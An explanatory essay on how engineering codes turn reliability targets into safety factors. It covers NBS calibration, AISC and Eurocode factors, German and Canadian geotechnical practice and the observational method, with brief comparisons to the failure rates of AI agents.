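JCSS considers three interpretations of the failure probability. On the frequentist interpretation, a probability of 1 in 1,000 means that about one in 1,000 similar structures will fail. JCSS rules this out for structural design because the data are nearly always too scarce and often too generic. On the purely formal interpretation, the probability has no meaning outside the procedure, so a code that assumed larger standard deviations and allowed a correspondingly higher probability of failure would be just as good if it produced the same designs. JCSS sees advantages in this interpretation but finds it hard to maintain,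 because engineers want to update the probabilities when new measurements arrive and use them to weigh cost against safety.

JCSS therefore adopts the Bayesian reading, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief. Der Kiureghian illustrates it with an engineer who needs to know the depth of bedrock under a site but has no time to drill. The depth is already fixed, so the probability that it lies between 20 and 25 metres describes the engineer's knowledge, not the rock. JCSS claims only that such probabilities will be right on average over many decisions, if the judgments behind them are neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic overall.

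That condition is hard to check. If 10,000 similar buildings each had a failure probability of 0.007% over 50 years, the expected number of failures would be less than one. If the true probability were three times as high, the expected number would be about two, and nobody could reliably tell the two cases apart by counting failures. The calculated probabilities also leave out gross human errors, which JCSS counts among the main reasons they differ from real failure rates.

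Some engineers conclude that codes should keep deterministic methods until better data exist. JCSS replies in the introduction to its model code that data are scarce under either approach, and adds in *Annex D* that a probabilistic calculation at least makes the unavoidable judgment explicit. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a safety factor avoids the problem, but it is less convincing as a defence of publishing the result as a probability. Most people who read "0.007%" on a certificate will take it for a forecast, whereas a safety factor of 2.4 does not look like one.

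### Equal probabilities and unequal failures

Two agents that each misdirect one payment in 100,000 have the same failure probability, even if one typically loses €50 each time and the other €5,000. Similarly, Broccardo and Royset object in *Beyond the Design Point* that the reliability index, β, measures how likely a structure is to cross the failure boundary but not how far past it the structure will go.

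Broccardo and Royset give an example with one type of beam and two kinds of load. One load is lognormal, and the other has a heavier upper tail, so its rare extremes are larger. They adjusted the loads so that the beam has the same probability of failure under each, 0.0245%, or a β of 3.49. They then calculated what they call a buffered index for each load. It starts from all the cases in which the beam fails and adds the nearest misses until the average margin of the whole group is zero. Worse failures take more near misses to balance, which makes the group more probable. Converting that probability back into an index gives 3.194 for the heavy-tailed load and 3.208 for the lognormal one.

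The ranking is the one they expected, but the gap is small. The probabilities are 0.070% and 0.067%, a far smaller difference than the twelvefold one between normal and lognormal assumptions for the earlier beam. The buffered index also depends even more heavily on the tail, where data are scarcest, and it measures severity only by how far the load exceeds the resistance. Broccardo and Royset rightly point out that a sudden, brittle collapse is worse than a slow one that people can see coming, but the two could have the same buffered index. A certifier who cares about the difference has to define them as separate limit states and set a stricter limit for the sudden one.

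## How code committees turned reliability targets into factors

Few structural designers calculate a reliability index. Code committees do it beforehand and publish load and resistance factors that should give an ordinary beam or column roughly the target reliability. Engineers call this calibration. Most later committees followed the method in a 1980 National Bureau of Standards report, usually cited as NBS Special Publication 577.

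The report was meant to give designers one set of load factors for every common material. The American codes for steel, concrete and other materials were each moving towards separate factors, and according to NIST, people worried that the codes would end up with incompatible loads. A designer who put concrete floors on a steel frame might then have needed two sets of load calculations for one building. To prevent this, Ellingwood brought Galambos, Cornell and the concrete specialist James MacGregor to the Bureau in the summer of 1979 to derive the shared factors.

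### Statistics for loads and strengths

The team first estimated how real loads and strengths compare with the figures designers use. Variation here means the standard deviation as a percentage of the average.

| Quantity | Average, as a multiple of the designer's figure | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| Dead load | 1.05 | 10% |
| Largest live load in 50 years | 1.00 | 25% |
| Largest snow load in 50 years | 0.82 | 26% |
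| Largest wind load in 50 years | 0.78 | 37% |
| Bending strength of a steel beam | 1.07 | 13% |
| Bending strength of a typical concrete beam | 1.05 | 11% |

The figures for the steel beam combine three comparisons. On average, beams in laboratory tests were 1.02 times as strong as theory predicts, steel from the mill had 1.05 times the specified yield stress, and the dimensions matched the handbook, a ratio of 1.00. Multiplying the three ratios gives 1.07. Their coefficients of variation were 6%, 10% and 5%, and the square root of the sum of their squares is 13%.

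Some entries rest on opinion. The team set the average dead load at 1.05 because many in the profession felt that designers tend to underestimate it. Where data were scarce, an expert could estimate a range likely to contain 95% of the values, and the team took a quarter of that range as the standard deviation. The team also did not use newer load models, even promising ones, because it thought a national standard should include only thoroughly validated models.

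### The reliability of accepted designs

Next, the team calculated β over 50 years for members that only just satisfied the codes of the 1970s, and found that it varied widely.

| Member | β |
|---|---|
| Brick wall, inspected during construction | 7.4 |
| The same wall, not inspected | 4.7 |
| Factory-made prestressed concrete beam | 3.6 |
| Steel beam supporting a large floor area | 3.1 |
| Concrete beam with minimum steel against shear, a sudden diagonal failure | 2.0 |
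| Steel beam in an earthquake, Boston | 2.0 |
| Steel beam in an earthquake, Los Angeles | 1.5 |

Taken literally, the results meant that the inspected wall would fail about once in 15 trillion cases and the Los Angeles beam about once in 15. Nobody believed either number, but the team had calculated every value in the table the same way, so the table could still show where the old codes required one member to be much safer than another.

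### Choosing the targets

Many common members had reliability indices between 2.5 and 3.0, and engineers generally agreed that such designs were satisfactory. The team accordingly set targets of 3.0 for dead load with live load or snow, 2.5 for combinations with wind and 1.75 for combinations with earthquakes.

Reliability indices were lower for wind and earthquake loads than for the weight of a building's contents, partly because the old codes had allowed a third more stress when wind or earthquake loads were present. The team suspected that some of the shortfall for wind was not real, because the calculation ignored how wall panels and neighbouring members share the load. It kept the lower values because structures "do not seem to experience problems", but challenged the profession to justify the gap or close it, and left that debate for elsewhere.

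This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the deficiencies the Bureau's own investigators found in the codes after Hurricane Camille and the San Fernando earthquake. Better maps and load values could correct some of those deficiencies, but a target copied from existing practice could not.

The team used a still lower reliability target, 2.0, for wind that opposes dead load, as happened at the Ferrybridge cooling towers. This target led to a wind factor of about 1.25, which the team raised to 1.3 to match the other wind combination. The National Bureau of Standards notes that a target of 2.5 would have required a factor of 1.5. A factor of 1.5 covers a wind speed 22% higher than the designer assumed, compared with 14% for a factor of 1.3.

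### Solving for the factors

With the targets fixed, a computer could find the strength that gives a beam a β of exactly 3.0 for any mixture of dead and live load. Any fixed pair of load factors requires slightly too much strength for some mixtures and too little for others, so the team looked for the pair that minimized the squared differences from the computed strengths, giving more weight to common mixtures. The heaviest weight went to a live load twice the dead load for steel beams, and half the dead load for concrete beams. These weights were estimates based on little data, but the results were not very sensitive to them.

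The best factors depended on the material. With a factor of 1.2 on dead load, the best values for steel beams were a live load factor of 2.10 and a resistance factor φ of 0.96. For a typical concrete beam, they were 1.83 and 0.87. For one kind of brick wall, with a reliability target of 7.5 to match existing practice, they were 4.10 and 0.38. The team wanted a single set of load factors, so it had to compromise. Both 1.6 and 1.7 worked for live load and snow, and the team chose 1.6 to give the committees for each material more room in setting φ. The best φ then became 0.78 for the steel beam and 0.81 for the concrete one.

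The team also compromised on the dead load factor. The calculations supported about 1.10, but the team chose 1.2 because it doubted that the profession would accept a value so low.

The committees for steel, concrete, timber and masonry made the last choice, the value of φ, and could set it to suit their own targets. For a steel beam with equal dead and live loads, a φ of 0.80 gives a β of 3.1, 0.85 gives 2.8 and 0.90 gives 2.5. The American steel code uses 0.90. *Keeping Pace with Evolving Load Standards* (Rosowsky, Gromala and Line, 2006) puts β for steel beams designed with separate factors at 2.2 to 2.7, below the headline target of 3.0. Bolts and welds can have a much higher target (4.5 in the 1980 examples) because a failed connection can have very serious consequences and a stronger one costs little.

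The new factors made reliability more even. Under the old steel code, β for typical beams ranged from 2.1 to 3.1, depending on the loads and the floor area. With the new load factors and a φ of 0.85, it stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 in the team's examples. Changes in the required beam strength ranged from a 7% reduction to an 18% increase, with the largest increases where wind was important.

### The committee calculates and the designer multiplies

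The National Bureau of Standards stresses that designers never have to consider probabilities as such, and describes deriving the factors as an elaborate research task for code writers. The committee applies a probabilistic criterion to a whole class of structures and uses it to set the factors in the deterministic criterion that a designer applies to a single beam.

One advantage is that a small group with the necessary data does the difficult calculation once, in public, where others can criticise it. A checker can then verify any particular beam with a calculator. The drawback is that a designer cannot tell from the code how the team arrived at 1.6, that steel alone would have needed 2.10, or that the targets for wind and earthquakes were lower. If the committee has misjudged a load, every designer who follows the code correctly will repeat the mistake.

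### What calibration to past practice proves

Calibration sets the target reliability for new designs from existing designs that have performed acceptably. If the team had underestimated how much live loads vary, the floor beams of the 1970s would be less reliable than calculated, but so would the new ones, by a similar amount. The new beams would still be about as safe as the old ones, which had served well. This holds even if nobody knows the true probability of failure, because β is used only to compare the two.

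So success in use does not confirm the calculated probabilities. Rosowsky and colleagues recalculated β for wooden members with updated load data and found that it ranged from 1.9 to 3.5, although the code writers had aimed for 2.3 to 2.5. The 1980 report had put the variation in the largest snow load at 26%, but newer regional analyses put it between 53% and 60%. No roof had become weaker, and Rosowsky and colleagues expressly did not conclude that the timber code was unsafe.

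In ASPIRE's *AASHTO LRFD* (2008), the engineer Dennis Mertz reports that girders in some short-span bridges have a β of only 1.5, or about 6 failures in 100, yet nobody considers these bridges unsafe. One explanation is that β is calculated for a single girder, but when a girder in a bridge starts to yield, the concrete deck can pass its load to the neighbouring girders.

The errors cancel only if new structures resemble the old ones. A lighter roofing material makes snow a larger share of the total load, so a mistake about snow matters more than it did in the heavier roofs used for calibration. A good record is also weak evidence that structures can withstand loads that have not yet occurred, as with the weaker cooling towers still standing after Ferrybridge.

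Critics can object that the procedure is circular. Earlier committees chose safety factors by judgment, and the new committee calculated the reliability those factors produced and adopted it as the target. Mertz acknowledges this for bridges, where every target comes from comparison with a practice that used subjective factors, and concludes that the level of safety is still relatively subjective.

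Calibration takes only the general level of safety from past practice. The National Bureau of Standards points out that if every design stayed the same, there would be no reason to change the code. Existing members had reliability indices from 1.5 to over 7, a spread nobody had chosen deliberately. The new factors narrowed that spread while keeping the average close to what experience supported.

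This shows that the exercise was not pointless, but it does not justify the reliability level itself. Calibration preserved the existing average, even if that was too low or wastefully high. For ordinary floors, the long record makes a serious shortfall unlikely. The same argument is much weaker for earthquakes, which test few buildings in any decade, and weaker still for AI agents, which have almost no such record.

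### Adoption by steel and bridge designers

The load factors first appeared in the 1982 edition of the American load standard. According to NIST, the 1986 steel code and a 1995 code for engineered timber adopted them, and two decades of further research led to only minor changes in the load combinations.

The bridge committee applied the same method to a sample of bridges designed under an earlier code. It found an average failure probability of about 2 in 10,000 for each member, which corresponds to a β of 3.5. This value became the target for new bridges. Pierce reports that the bridge authorities accepted the alternative, allowable stress design, until 2002 and no longer update its rules.

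For steel buildings, the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC) published a code with separate factors in 1986 but left the allowable stress code in force and issued a new edition of it in 1989, so designers could use either. By 2001, AISC had decided that it needed a single code, after what its magazine, Modern Steel Construction (2001), called countless debates. An editorial in Modern Steel Construction (2004) said that AISC had probably made a mistake by not withdrawing the old code in 1986.

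### The return of allowable stress design

The new code also kept the old method. AISC's *Specification for Structural Steel Buildings* (9 March 2005) was the first to cover both methods together, and designers may use either. Louis Geschwindner, a vice president of the institute, had already said that it did not intend to phase out allowable stress design, as Ericksen reported in *It's No Longer ASD vs. LRFD* (2004). The steel code would have a method that used unfactored loads as long as the national load standard included combinations for them.

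Practising engineers had resisted the 1986 method. Ericksen, a senior adviser at AISC, writes that many saw it as difficult and "foisted on the industry by the academic community". More than two-thirds of the committee that wrote the 2005 code came from design firms or steel fabricators.

The old method also looked easier than it should have, because its code had hardly changed since 1961 and lacked much of what engineers had learned since. One designer said they would use the old code if the newer one required a check on leaning columns, which rely on the rest of the frame to stay upright. The columns would need that support whichever code the designer used. The 2005 edition removed this reason for choosing the old method by giving both methods the same strength formulas. Geschwindner (2005) explains in *All About Flexure* that the only difference on the strength side is that one method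 multiplies the calculated strength by φ and the other divides it by a safety factor, Ω (omega).

The rule that links the two comes from Duncan, Fenves and Iwankiw (2006), in *Determination of Allowable Strength Design Safety Factors in the 2005 AISC Specification*. It assumes a live load three times the dead load, the ratio at which the writers of the 1986 code had matched it to the allowable stress code of 1978. If the dead load is D and the live load 3D, then

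(1.2D + 1.6 × 3D) / (D + 3D) = 6D / 4D = 1.5

The factored load is therefore 1.5 times the plain load, and the methods require the same strength if

Ω = 1.5 / φ

For a beam that fails by yielding, φ is 0.90 and Ω is 1.67. For steel that fractures in tension, φ is 0.75 and Ω is 2.00, and for concrete crushing under the base of a column, they are 0.60 and 2.50. Designers can read both results side by side in a table. In one draft table, a steel column could carry 1,059 kips (thousands of pounds) by the old method and 1,588 by the new. The second number is 1.5 times the first because the designer compares it with factored loads.

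The value of 1.67 is the old safety factor of 5/3, which came from judgment. The 1986 committee matched its separate factors to the code that contained 5/3, and the 2005 committee converted those factors back to 1.67. This history illustrates the circularity objection, but the process was not completely circular, because Galambos (2006) reports that the resistance factors in the 2005 code came from reliability analyses with new data on steel structures.

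The two methods match exactly only when live load is three-quarters of the total load. At that ratio, a beam carrying a total load of 100 units needs a resistance of 167 by either method, but at other ratios the methods diverge as before. AISC thus kept the familiar format and accepted its less even reliability. A designer who uses the old method on a heavy concrete floor needs some extra steel.

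### The European target

EN 1990, the Eurocode on which the others are based, has a target β of 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary design situations. By the usual conversion, this makes failure about 19 times less likely than the American target of 3.0 over the same period. This does not necessarily make European floors 19 times safer, because American and European reliability calculations can assume different probability distributions. For example, the American team assumed a normal distribution for the strength of concrete members, while *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) uses a lognormal one. For the beam in the previous section, switching distributions in this way for both load and resistance changed the failure probability almost twelvefold.

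Köhler and colleagues tested whether designs that satisfy the Eurocodes reach a β of 3.8. They wrote 810 design equations covering nine combinations of material and failure mode, from steel beams to pile foundations, with different shares of permanent load, wind, snow and the load from people and goods. For each equation, they calculated the smallest member that passes, and then its β. They adapted the statistics from *Reliability background of the Eurocodes*, by Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues, and gave common structures more weight in the averages.

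The Eurocodes offer three ways to combine loads, and each country chooses one. The simplest multiplies permanent loads by 1.35 and variable loads by 1.5. For 50 units of permanent load and 50 units of variable load from people and goods, this gives 142.5. The other two allow for the chance that the loads will not all be high together, so each takes the larger of two totals, which is about 132 in this example.

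| Method of combining loads | Average β | Standard deviation of β |
|---|---|---|
| All loads fully factored | 3.74 | 0.46 |
| Larger of two totals, each with one kind of load reduced | 3.51 | 0.39 |
| The same, but the first total omits variable loads | 3.48 | 0.37 |

The simplest method comes closest to the target on average but has the widest scatter. Designs that just pass it have reliability indices between 2.4 and 4.5, or notional failure probabilities between about 1 in 120 and 1 in 290,000. A designer whose beam just passes cannot know where in this range it lies.

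Different countries have used all three methods for about 20 years, and Köhler and colleagues know of no reports that any of them has led to more failures. This is mildly reassuring, but ordinary failure records would be unlikely to show the difference between the averages of 3.74 and 3.48, which correspond to about 1 failure in 11,000 and 1 in 4,000 over 50 years.

### How much better the factors could be

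Köhler and colleagues then repeated the optimisation with a separate factor for each kind of variable load. The optimised factors were 1.19 for permanent loads, 1.60 for people and goods, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow. Using three variable-load factors instead of one reduced the standard deviation of β by nearly half, from 0.46 to 0.24. They argue that the present scatter wastes material, which matters in an industry that uses so much of it. The first two factors are almost identical to the American 1.2 and 1.6, but this is partly coincidence because the codes define loads and strengths differently.

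Raising the snow factor from 1.5 to 2.35 may not be necessary. Designers take wind and snow loads from national maps, and Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025), in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors*, found that the maps in several European countries contain values that are high, either deliberately or incidentally. If analysts count this hidden margin, existing designs meet the Eurocode targets. If they ignore it, the factors seem too low and the recommended remedy is to use more concrete and steel. Köhler and colleagues assumed that the characteristic snow load has exactly a 2% chance of being exceeded in a year, so their calculation would miss any extra margin in the maps. The reliability of a beam therefore depends on both the factor and the map, and a committee that recalibrates one without checking the other can easily get the wrong answer.

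The second generation of the Eurocodes also changes who does the probability work. An annex to the 2023 concrete standard lets designers lower the factor on material strength if they have better information, such as measurements or stricter quality control. Its formula turns a reliability target into a factor in a single line:

γ = exp(0.8 × β × V) / μ

Here γ divides the strength, V is the variation in strength, μ is the ratio of average to characteristic strength, and 0.8 is a standard allowance for how much resistance contributes to the total uncertainty. For a β of 3.8 and a μ of 1.2, a variation of 15% gives a factor of 1.31. If better quality control reduces the variation to 10%, the factor drops to 1.13. The designer still needs only a calculator, but now provides some of the statistics that a committee used to provide.

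*Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors* (2026) compares this formula with more exact methods. In one example, a member with a factor of 1.6 has a β of 4.29 according to the formula but only 3.57 in a simulation, so it meets a target of 3.8 only if the formula is used. In another, raising the variation of the most important input from 6% to 15% cuts β from about 5 to about 3. Some of the gap in the first example probably comes from the assumed distributions, because the formula suits lognormal strengths and the comparison used normal ones. But the annex does not specify a distribution, so two designers with the same measurements could justify different answers.

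## Why geotechnical codes were slower to adopt probabilities

The American committee of 1980 could describe the strength of steel beams with one average and one measure of variation, because mills make much the same product for every building. Geotechnical engineers have no such figures for the ground under a particular foundation. From 1978, German engineers tried to base their geotechnical standards on probabilities, but they gave up. They eventually adopted separate safety factors, which they set to reproduce the old single ones. Canadian engineers later partly got around the problem by linking the factor to how well the designer knows the site.

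### What makes ground different

A contractor can send back a weak batch of concrete but has to build on whatever soil the site has. The engineer also sees very little of that soil. Four boreholes, each 10 centimetres wide, pass through less than a ten-thousandth of the area under a building 20 metres square. Even at a borehole, the engineer often measures something other than strength, such as the force needed to push a steel cone into the soil, and converts it with an approximate formula. *Reliability-based verification of limit states for geotechnical structures* (Van Den Eijnden, Knuuti and colleagues, 2024), a European Commission guideline, counts this conversion as a separate source of uncertainty, alongside natural variability, measurement errors and errors in the calculation models.

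Statistics can deal with some of this. Burlon, in *2nde Generation of Eurocode 7*, gives a formula from the new edition of the European geotechnical code for the characteristic value of a soil property:

Xk = Xmean × (1 − t × V / √N)

Here N is the number of tests, V is the variation between their results, and t is a standard statistical allowance that is larger when there are fewer tests. Suppose tests on a clay give an average strength of 100 kilopascals with a variation of 30%. The designer may assume a strength of 49 kilopascals with three tests, 83 with ten, and 91 with thirty. The designer can therefore estimate how much further tests would raise the strength the design may rely on.

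But the formula assumes that all the tests come from the same kind of soil. A pocket of peat between the boreholes has no effect on N or V. *Design of Geostructural Systems* (Vardanega and Bolton, 2015) reproduces a list of six kinds of geotechnical uncertainty that the engineer McMahon drew up in 1985. It includes unknown geological conditions, designing against the wrong failure mode, human error and late changes to the design. Only one of the six, the chance that soil properties are more variable or more biased than the designer estimated, is well suited to statistics.

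Bolton had gone further in 1981 and argued that engineers should never use statistics for errors in their models. His example was a biased penny. Calculating the odds of ten heads in a row means assuming that the penny is fair, which is the thing in doubt. He preferred to put carefully selected worst-case values into a deterministic calculation of a validated failure mode. His objection is sound, but it also applies to deterministic methods, because worst-case values for the wrong failure mode also give the wrong answer. Most of the protection in Bolton's method therefore comes from validating the failure mode.

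### The German attempt

In 1976 the Joint Committee on Structural Safety adopted reliability theory as the common basis for the future Eurocodes. Two years later G. Breitschaft, the president of a German government institute for building technology, presented the concept to Germany's National Geotechnical Conference. According to *Reliability Theory and Safety in German Geotechnical Design* (Schuppener and Heibaum, 2011), the theory attracted standards writers because they expected it to let them state loads in the same way for every material, derive resistances rationally, and reach a consistent level of safety across different types of construction. They also expected the results to depend only on verified technical data, not on subjective experience. As in the United States, committees would calculate the probabilities and publish factors for designers.

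The conference did not take up the subject again until a special session in 1982. Some early results were encouraging. An engineer named Pottharst had studied shallow foundations, which spread a building's weight over soil near the surface. The German standard required a single safety factor of 2.0 against the soil giving way. Pottharst found that this led to uneven levels of safety, and that factors derived from statistics made them more even and higher. He also allowed for averaging. A foundation fails along a whole surface in the soil, which passes through both strong and weak spots, so the average strength along the surface varies less than individual test results do. But Pottharst warned that there was too little evidence about very low and very high strengths, the tails on which the failure probability mostly depends.

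A panel of prominent engineers then debated the concept. Lackner said that excavations and soil tests never provide enough data to calculate a probability. Vollenweider, from Switzerland, made a similar point about data and added that soil's properties are not set by a formula and that geotechnical engineers see only a limited part of the structure they are designing. Kramer objected to probability distributions without upper or lower limits, because soil cannot have the extreme strengths they allow. Smoltczyk argued that damage usually comes from undetected hazards in the ground. Blaut pointed out that the method ignores human error, which he considered the main cause of damage.

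Three members of the panel were in favour, four were against and five were undecided.

Pottharst had already addressed Kramer's objection by using a distribution for soil friction with a lower limit. Lackner's objection is a matter of degree, and the panel generally agreed that the profession needed more thorough site investigations and databases of soil properties. More data of the same kind would not resolve Smoltczyk's objection, because the data would still omit any hazard that the investigation missed.

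The German standards committee still decided in 1982 to introduce the new concept gradually, and nearly every university geotechnical department in the country worked on it. Criticism continued, and in 1984 Franke remarked that the colleagues most optimistic about the method were those least involved in the daily investigation of soil and rock. Heibaum found in 1987 that the factors needed for a constant level of safety depend on how many soil properties enter a calculation and how much each one varies. Engineers can usually make only a rough estimate of that variation, so a single published factor could not be right for every site. According to the foreword to a 1990 draft standard, years of research had not produced an indisputable scientific basis for "even a few of the partial factors".

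By then the committees no longer considered probabilities when discussing which factors to use. Probabilities still appeared in the rules for choosing characteristic values, such as Burlon's formula, and in an informative annex to the general Eurocode. Schuppener and Heibaum conclude that the attempt failed because adequate soil data exist only in exceptional cases and because the calculations took too long for a standard. Both had taken part in the debate they describe, Heibaum through the 1987 study and Schuppener as a critic of the draft Eurocode.

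The promise of 1978 also made failure more likely, because three soil tests cannot support a probability that has to come from verified data alone. Van Den Eijnden and colleagues now consider it problematic to read probabilities about the ground as frequencies, and treat them as degrees of belief, which can draw on experience from similar sites. Lackner's objection does not rule out this interpretation, but degrees of belief cannot be claimed to be free of subjective judgment, and that freedom was one of the main reasons for wanting probabilities.

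### Two factors made out of one

Germany still had to adopt separate factors, because the Eurocodes required them. In 1998 an advisory board of the German standards institute decided that any cost increase caused by a new standard needed justification. The first German geotechnical standard of this kind dated from 1934, and the committees considered the existing level of safety well proven. They also feared that altering an old building might require new foundations only because the rule had changed. A foundation designed with the new factors therefore had to be about the same size as before.

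The load factors were the general Eurocode values of 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.50 for variable ones, which structural engineers had set. Permanent loads usually dominate in geotechnical work, so the committee used a weighted average of 1.40. It then obtained the resistance factor by division. For the soil under a shallow foundation, where the old safety factor was 2.00, this gave

2.00 / 1.40 ≈ 1.40

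In Europe the designer divides the resistance by this factor, so a value above one makes the design more cautious. The same method gave a factor of about 1.1 for a foundation that might slide sideways, where the old safety factor had been 1.50. Schuppener and Heibaum conclude from this that "the partial safety concept is also a global safety concept", where "global" is the German term for a single factor.

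The arithmetic largely supports them. A foundation with a total load of 100 used to need a resistance of 200. With the new German factors, it needs 193 if permanent loads make up 80% of the total, and 206 if they make up 20%. For the same two mixtures, the American factors for a steel beam require 142 and 169. The American format clearly distinguishes predictable loads from unpredictable ones, while the German format hardly does.

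The format also lets the designer treat loads that stabilize a structure differently from loads that destabilize it. Burlon's tables for the new Eurocode multiply a permanent load by 1.35 when it pushes the structure towards failure, but by only 1.0 when it holds the structure in place. No single factor on the net load can do this, as the example of wind on a concrete wall showed. Schuppener and Heibaum also value having a common format, since engineers in all fields now use the same load factors.

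A more serious criticism is that the conversion preserved the fault that Pottharst had found. The American committee also started from past practice, but it calculated β for many kinds of member and used the results to reduce the variation between them. The German committees converted the old factors one check at a time, so if the factor of 2.00 gave uneven safety on different soils, its replacement does too. Schuppener and Heibaum answer that the old factors implicitly covered minor human errors, which a purely statistical factor would leave out. This justifies keeping the same average level of safety, but it doesn't justify the unevenness.

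### Where to apply the factor

Geotechnical engineers also disagreed about where in the calculation to apply the factor. One method divides the soil's properties, such as its friction, by a factor before calculating the foundation's resistance. The other calculates the resistance from unfactored properties and then reduces the result. The choice makes little difference for a steel beam in bending, because its strength is proportional to yield stress. It matters more for foundations, because their resistance is often not proportional to the soil's friction.

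Engineers express the friction of sand as an angle, roughly the steepest slope at which dry, loose sand will stand. The strength of the ground under a foundation rises sharply with this angle. A textbook formula for one part of that strength gives the following results when the designer divides the friction (the tangent of the angle) by 1.25.

| Friction angle | Reduction in strength under the foundation | Increase in the soil's push on a wall |
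|---|---|---|
| 20° | 31% | 15% |
| 30° | 43% | 23% |
| 40° | 55% | 31% |

The last column matters because soil can be both load and resistance. The soil behind a retaining wall pushes on it, and the soil under the wall's footing resists that push. Lower friction increases the push and reduces the resistance, so a single modest factor on friction changes both, by an amount that depends on the soil.

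Canadian engineers have tried both methods and generally settled on factoring the resistance, according to CSA Group's *CSA ISO 19901-4:17 (R2022)* (2017), the Canadian edition of an international standard for offshore foundations. The standard allows either method.

German engineers objected to factored soil properties partly because their effects were uneven. In 1991 Weißenbach showed that the draft German standard would make some retaining walls larger than before and others smaller. Reducing the friction in the calculation also changes the shape of the soil wedge assumed to slide, so the designer checks a failure that would not happen in that form. Weißenbach proposed calculating all forces with realistic soil properties and applying the factors at the end. The German committee adopted this for walls, foundations, piles and anchors, but kept factored soil properties for slopes, where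 German engineers had long used them.

Other European countries had different habits, so the 2004 edition of Eurocode 7 offered three design approaches and let each country choose between them for each type of check. Burlon reports that in the second generation of the code, each country still chooses whether to factor soil strength or resistance, and that national factors reflect local methods of investigation and calculation as well as reliability. When designers use computer models of the whole ground, the new code requires them to run the check both ways and accept the worse result. This avoids the argument over which method is right but requires a second calculation.

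### Factors tied to understanding and consequences

After settling where the factor belonged, Canadian code writers made its value depend on what the designer knows. CSA Group's *S6 14* (2014), an edition of the national bridge code, took a reliability-based approach to foundations. The designer decides whether the understanding of the site and of the calculation method is low, typical or high, and looks up the corresponding resistance factor. For the soil under a shallow foundation, the factors are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60. (These multiply the resistance, so lower values are more cautious.)

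A second number, the consequence factor, multiplies the resistance. It is 0.9 if failure would have serious consequences, 1.0 in typical cases and 1.15 if the consequences would be minor. The code's load factors are 1.2 for dead load and 1.7 for live load, so a foundation that carries 75 units of dead load and 25 of live load needs the following resistance.

| Understanding | Low consequences | Typical consequences | High consequences |
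|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 256 | 294 | 327 |
| Typical | 230 | 265 | 294 |
| High | 192 | 221 | 245 |

A designer with a typical bridge and a poorly understood site can build a foundation with a resistance of 294, or pay for more investigation and perhaps build one with 221. The possible reduction is larger for piles, the long columns that carry loads down to deeper soil. Naghibi and Fenton's *Considerations for Resistance Factor Calibration in the National Building Code of Canada* reproduces the resistance factors for a pile in compression. They range from 0.35, for a calculation with low understanding, to 0.70, for a load test with high understanding, so the second pile needs only half the resistance of the first.

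This partly answers the German objection that no single factor suits every site. The designer still applies a deterministic criterion, a number from a table, but the number now depends on the evidence. The weak point is the choice of row, because "high understanding" is a judgment, and the person making it usually works for someone who would save money from that rating.

The committee derived the factors from a target reliability. In the formulas that Naghibi and Fenton use, the resistance factor is proportional to exp(−βσ), where β is the target reliability index and σ is the combined uncertainty in the load and the ground. A stricter target lowers the factor, and better knowledge raises it by reducing σ. Because σ is large for soil, the factor is sensitive to the target. If σ is 0.45, raising β from 2.5 to 3.0 reduces the factor by a fifth.

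The bridge code's lifetime target is hard to determine. Its stated β is 3.75 for a single year. If a bridge's 75 years were independent trials, its lifetime β would be 2.5. But the ground under a bridge is the same every year, so a foundation that is strong enough in its first year will probably be strong enough in its tenth. Naghibi and Fenton conclude that the lifetime value could be anywhere from 2.5 to 3.75. Canada's building code aims for 3.0 over 50 years. If the bridge code already achieves 3.0, the typical factor for buildings can stay at 0.50. If it achieves only 2.5, the factor has to drop to 0.40, and foundations need 25% more resistance. Naghibi and Fenton think the first assumption is more reasonable, pending detailed calibration.

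### Similar answers from different codes

German and Canadian engineers arrived at their factors differently, but the overall margins are not far apart. For a shallow foundation, the German factors are equivalent to a single safety factor of about 2.0, and the Canadian ones to about 2.65 in the typical case. Vardanega and Bolton report closer agreement for one kind of pile in London clay, where most codes, with the notable exception of the Russian one, are equivalent to a single factor of about 2.5.

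The agreement between the German and Canadian figures is weaker evidence for them than it seems. Karl Terzaghi and Ralph Peck, two founders of modern soil mechanics, published customary safety factors in 1948, including 2 to 3 for shallow foundations, and both figures fall within that range. Vardanega and Bolton note that code writers generally set the lowest permitted factors by comparison with the traditional ones. Codes based on the same traditional factors would be similar whether or not those factors were right. As with American floor beams, the long record of what engineers have already built is better evidence.

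### The observational method

In 1969 Peck offered a different way to deal with uncertain ground, the observational method. The designer predicts how the structure will behave, monitors it during construction, and changes the design if the ground turns out worse or better than expected. Suppose a contractor is digging a basement next to an old house. The designer expects the basement wall to move 10 millimetres if the soil is as strong as it probably is, and 25 millimetres, enough to crack the house, if the soil is as weak as it might be. The designer plans one row of props for the first case and two for the second, and keeps the extra props on site. If the wall has already moved 8 millimetres when the hole is half dug, the crew installs the second row.

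The method replaces some of the safety margin with information. Terzaghi and Peck's 1948 list already lowered the safety factor for embankments from 1.5 to between 1.1 and 1.2 if engineers monitored them. Franke, the critic of the German programme, thought the method far superior to probabilities as an aid to geotechnical design.

The second generation of Eurocode 7 treats the observational method as one of four ways to show that a structure is safe, on the same level as calculation, testing and prescriptive rules. Schweckendiek and Korff quote the method's conditions in *2nd generation of Eurocode 7*. The designer has to prepare alternative designs that together cover every foreseeable response of the ground, and each design has to pass the usual checks on strength and movement. There must be a monitoring plan with threshold values, and a contingency plan for when measurements cross them.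 The contingency plan has to include ways to prevent immediate failure and instructions for switching to another of the prepared designs.

The method's most limiting condition is that monitoring must be able to detect a failure in its early stages. This allows the method for a wall that bends gradually but not for a brittle one that fails without warning. The measurements must also arrive in time for someone to act on them, which depends on management as much as on instruments. The early-detection condition would also exclude an AI agent whose first visible error is a payment that nobody can recover.

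The method also has practical drawbacks. According to Vardanega and Bolton, Peck considered it essential that the design could be changed during construction, and this affects how clients and contractors write their contracts. Schweckendiek and Korff warn that high costs will soon cancel the benefit if the designer is careless in choosing the range of soil conditions for each alternative.

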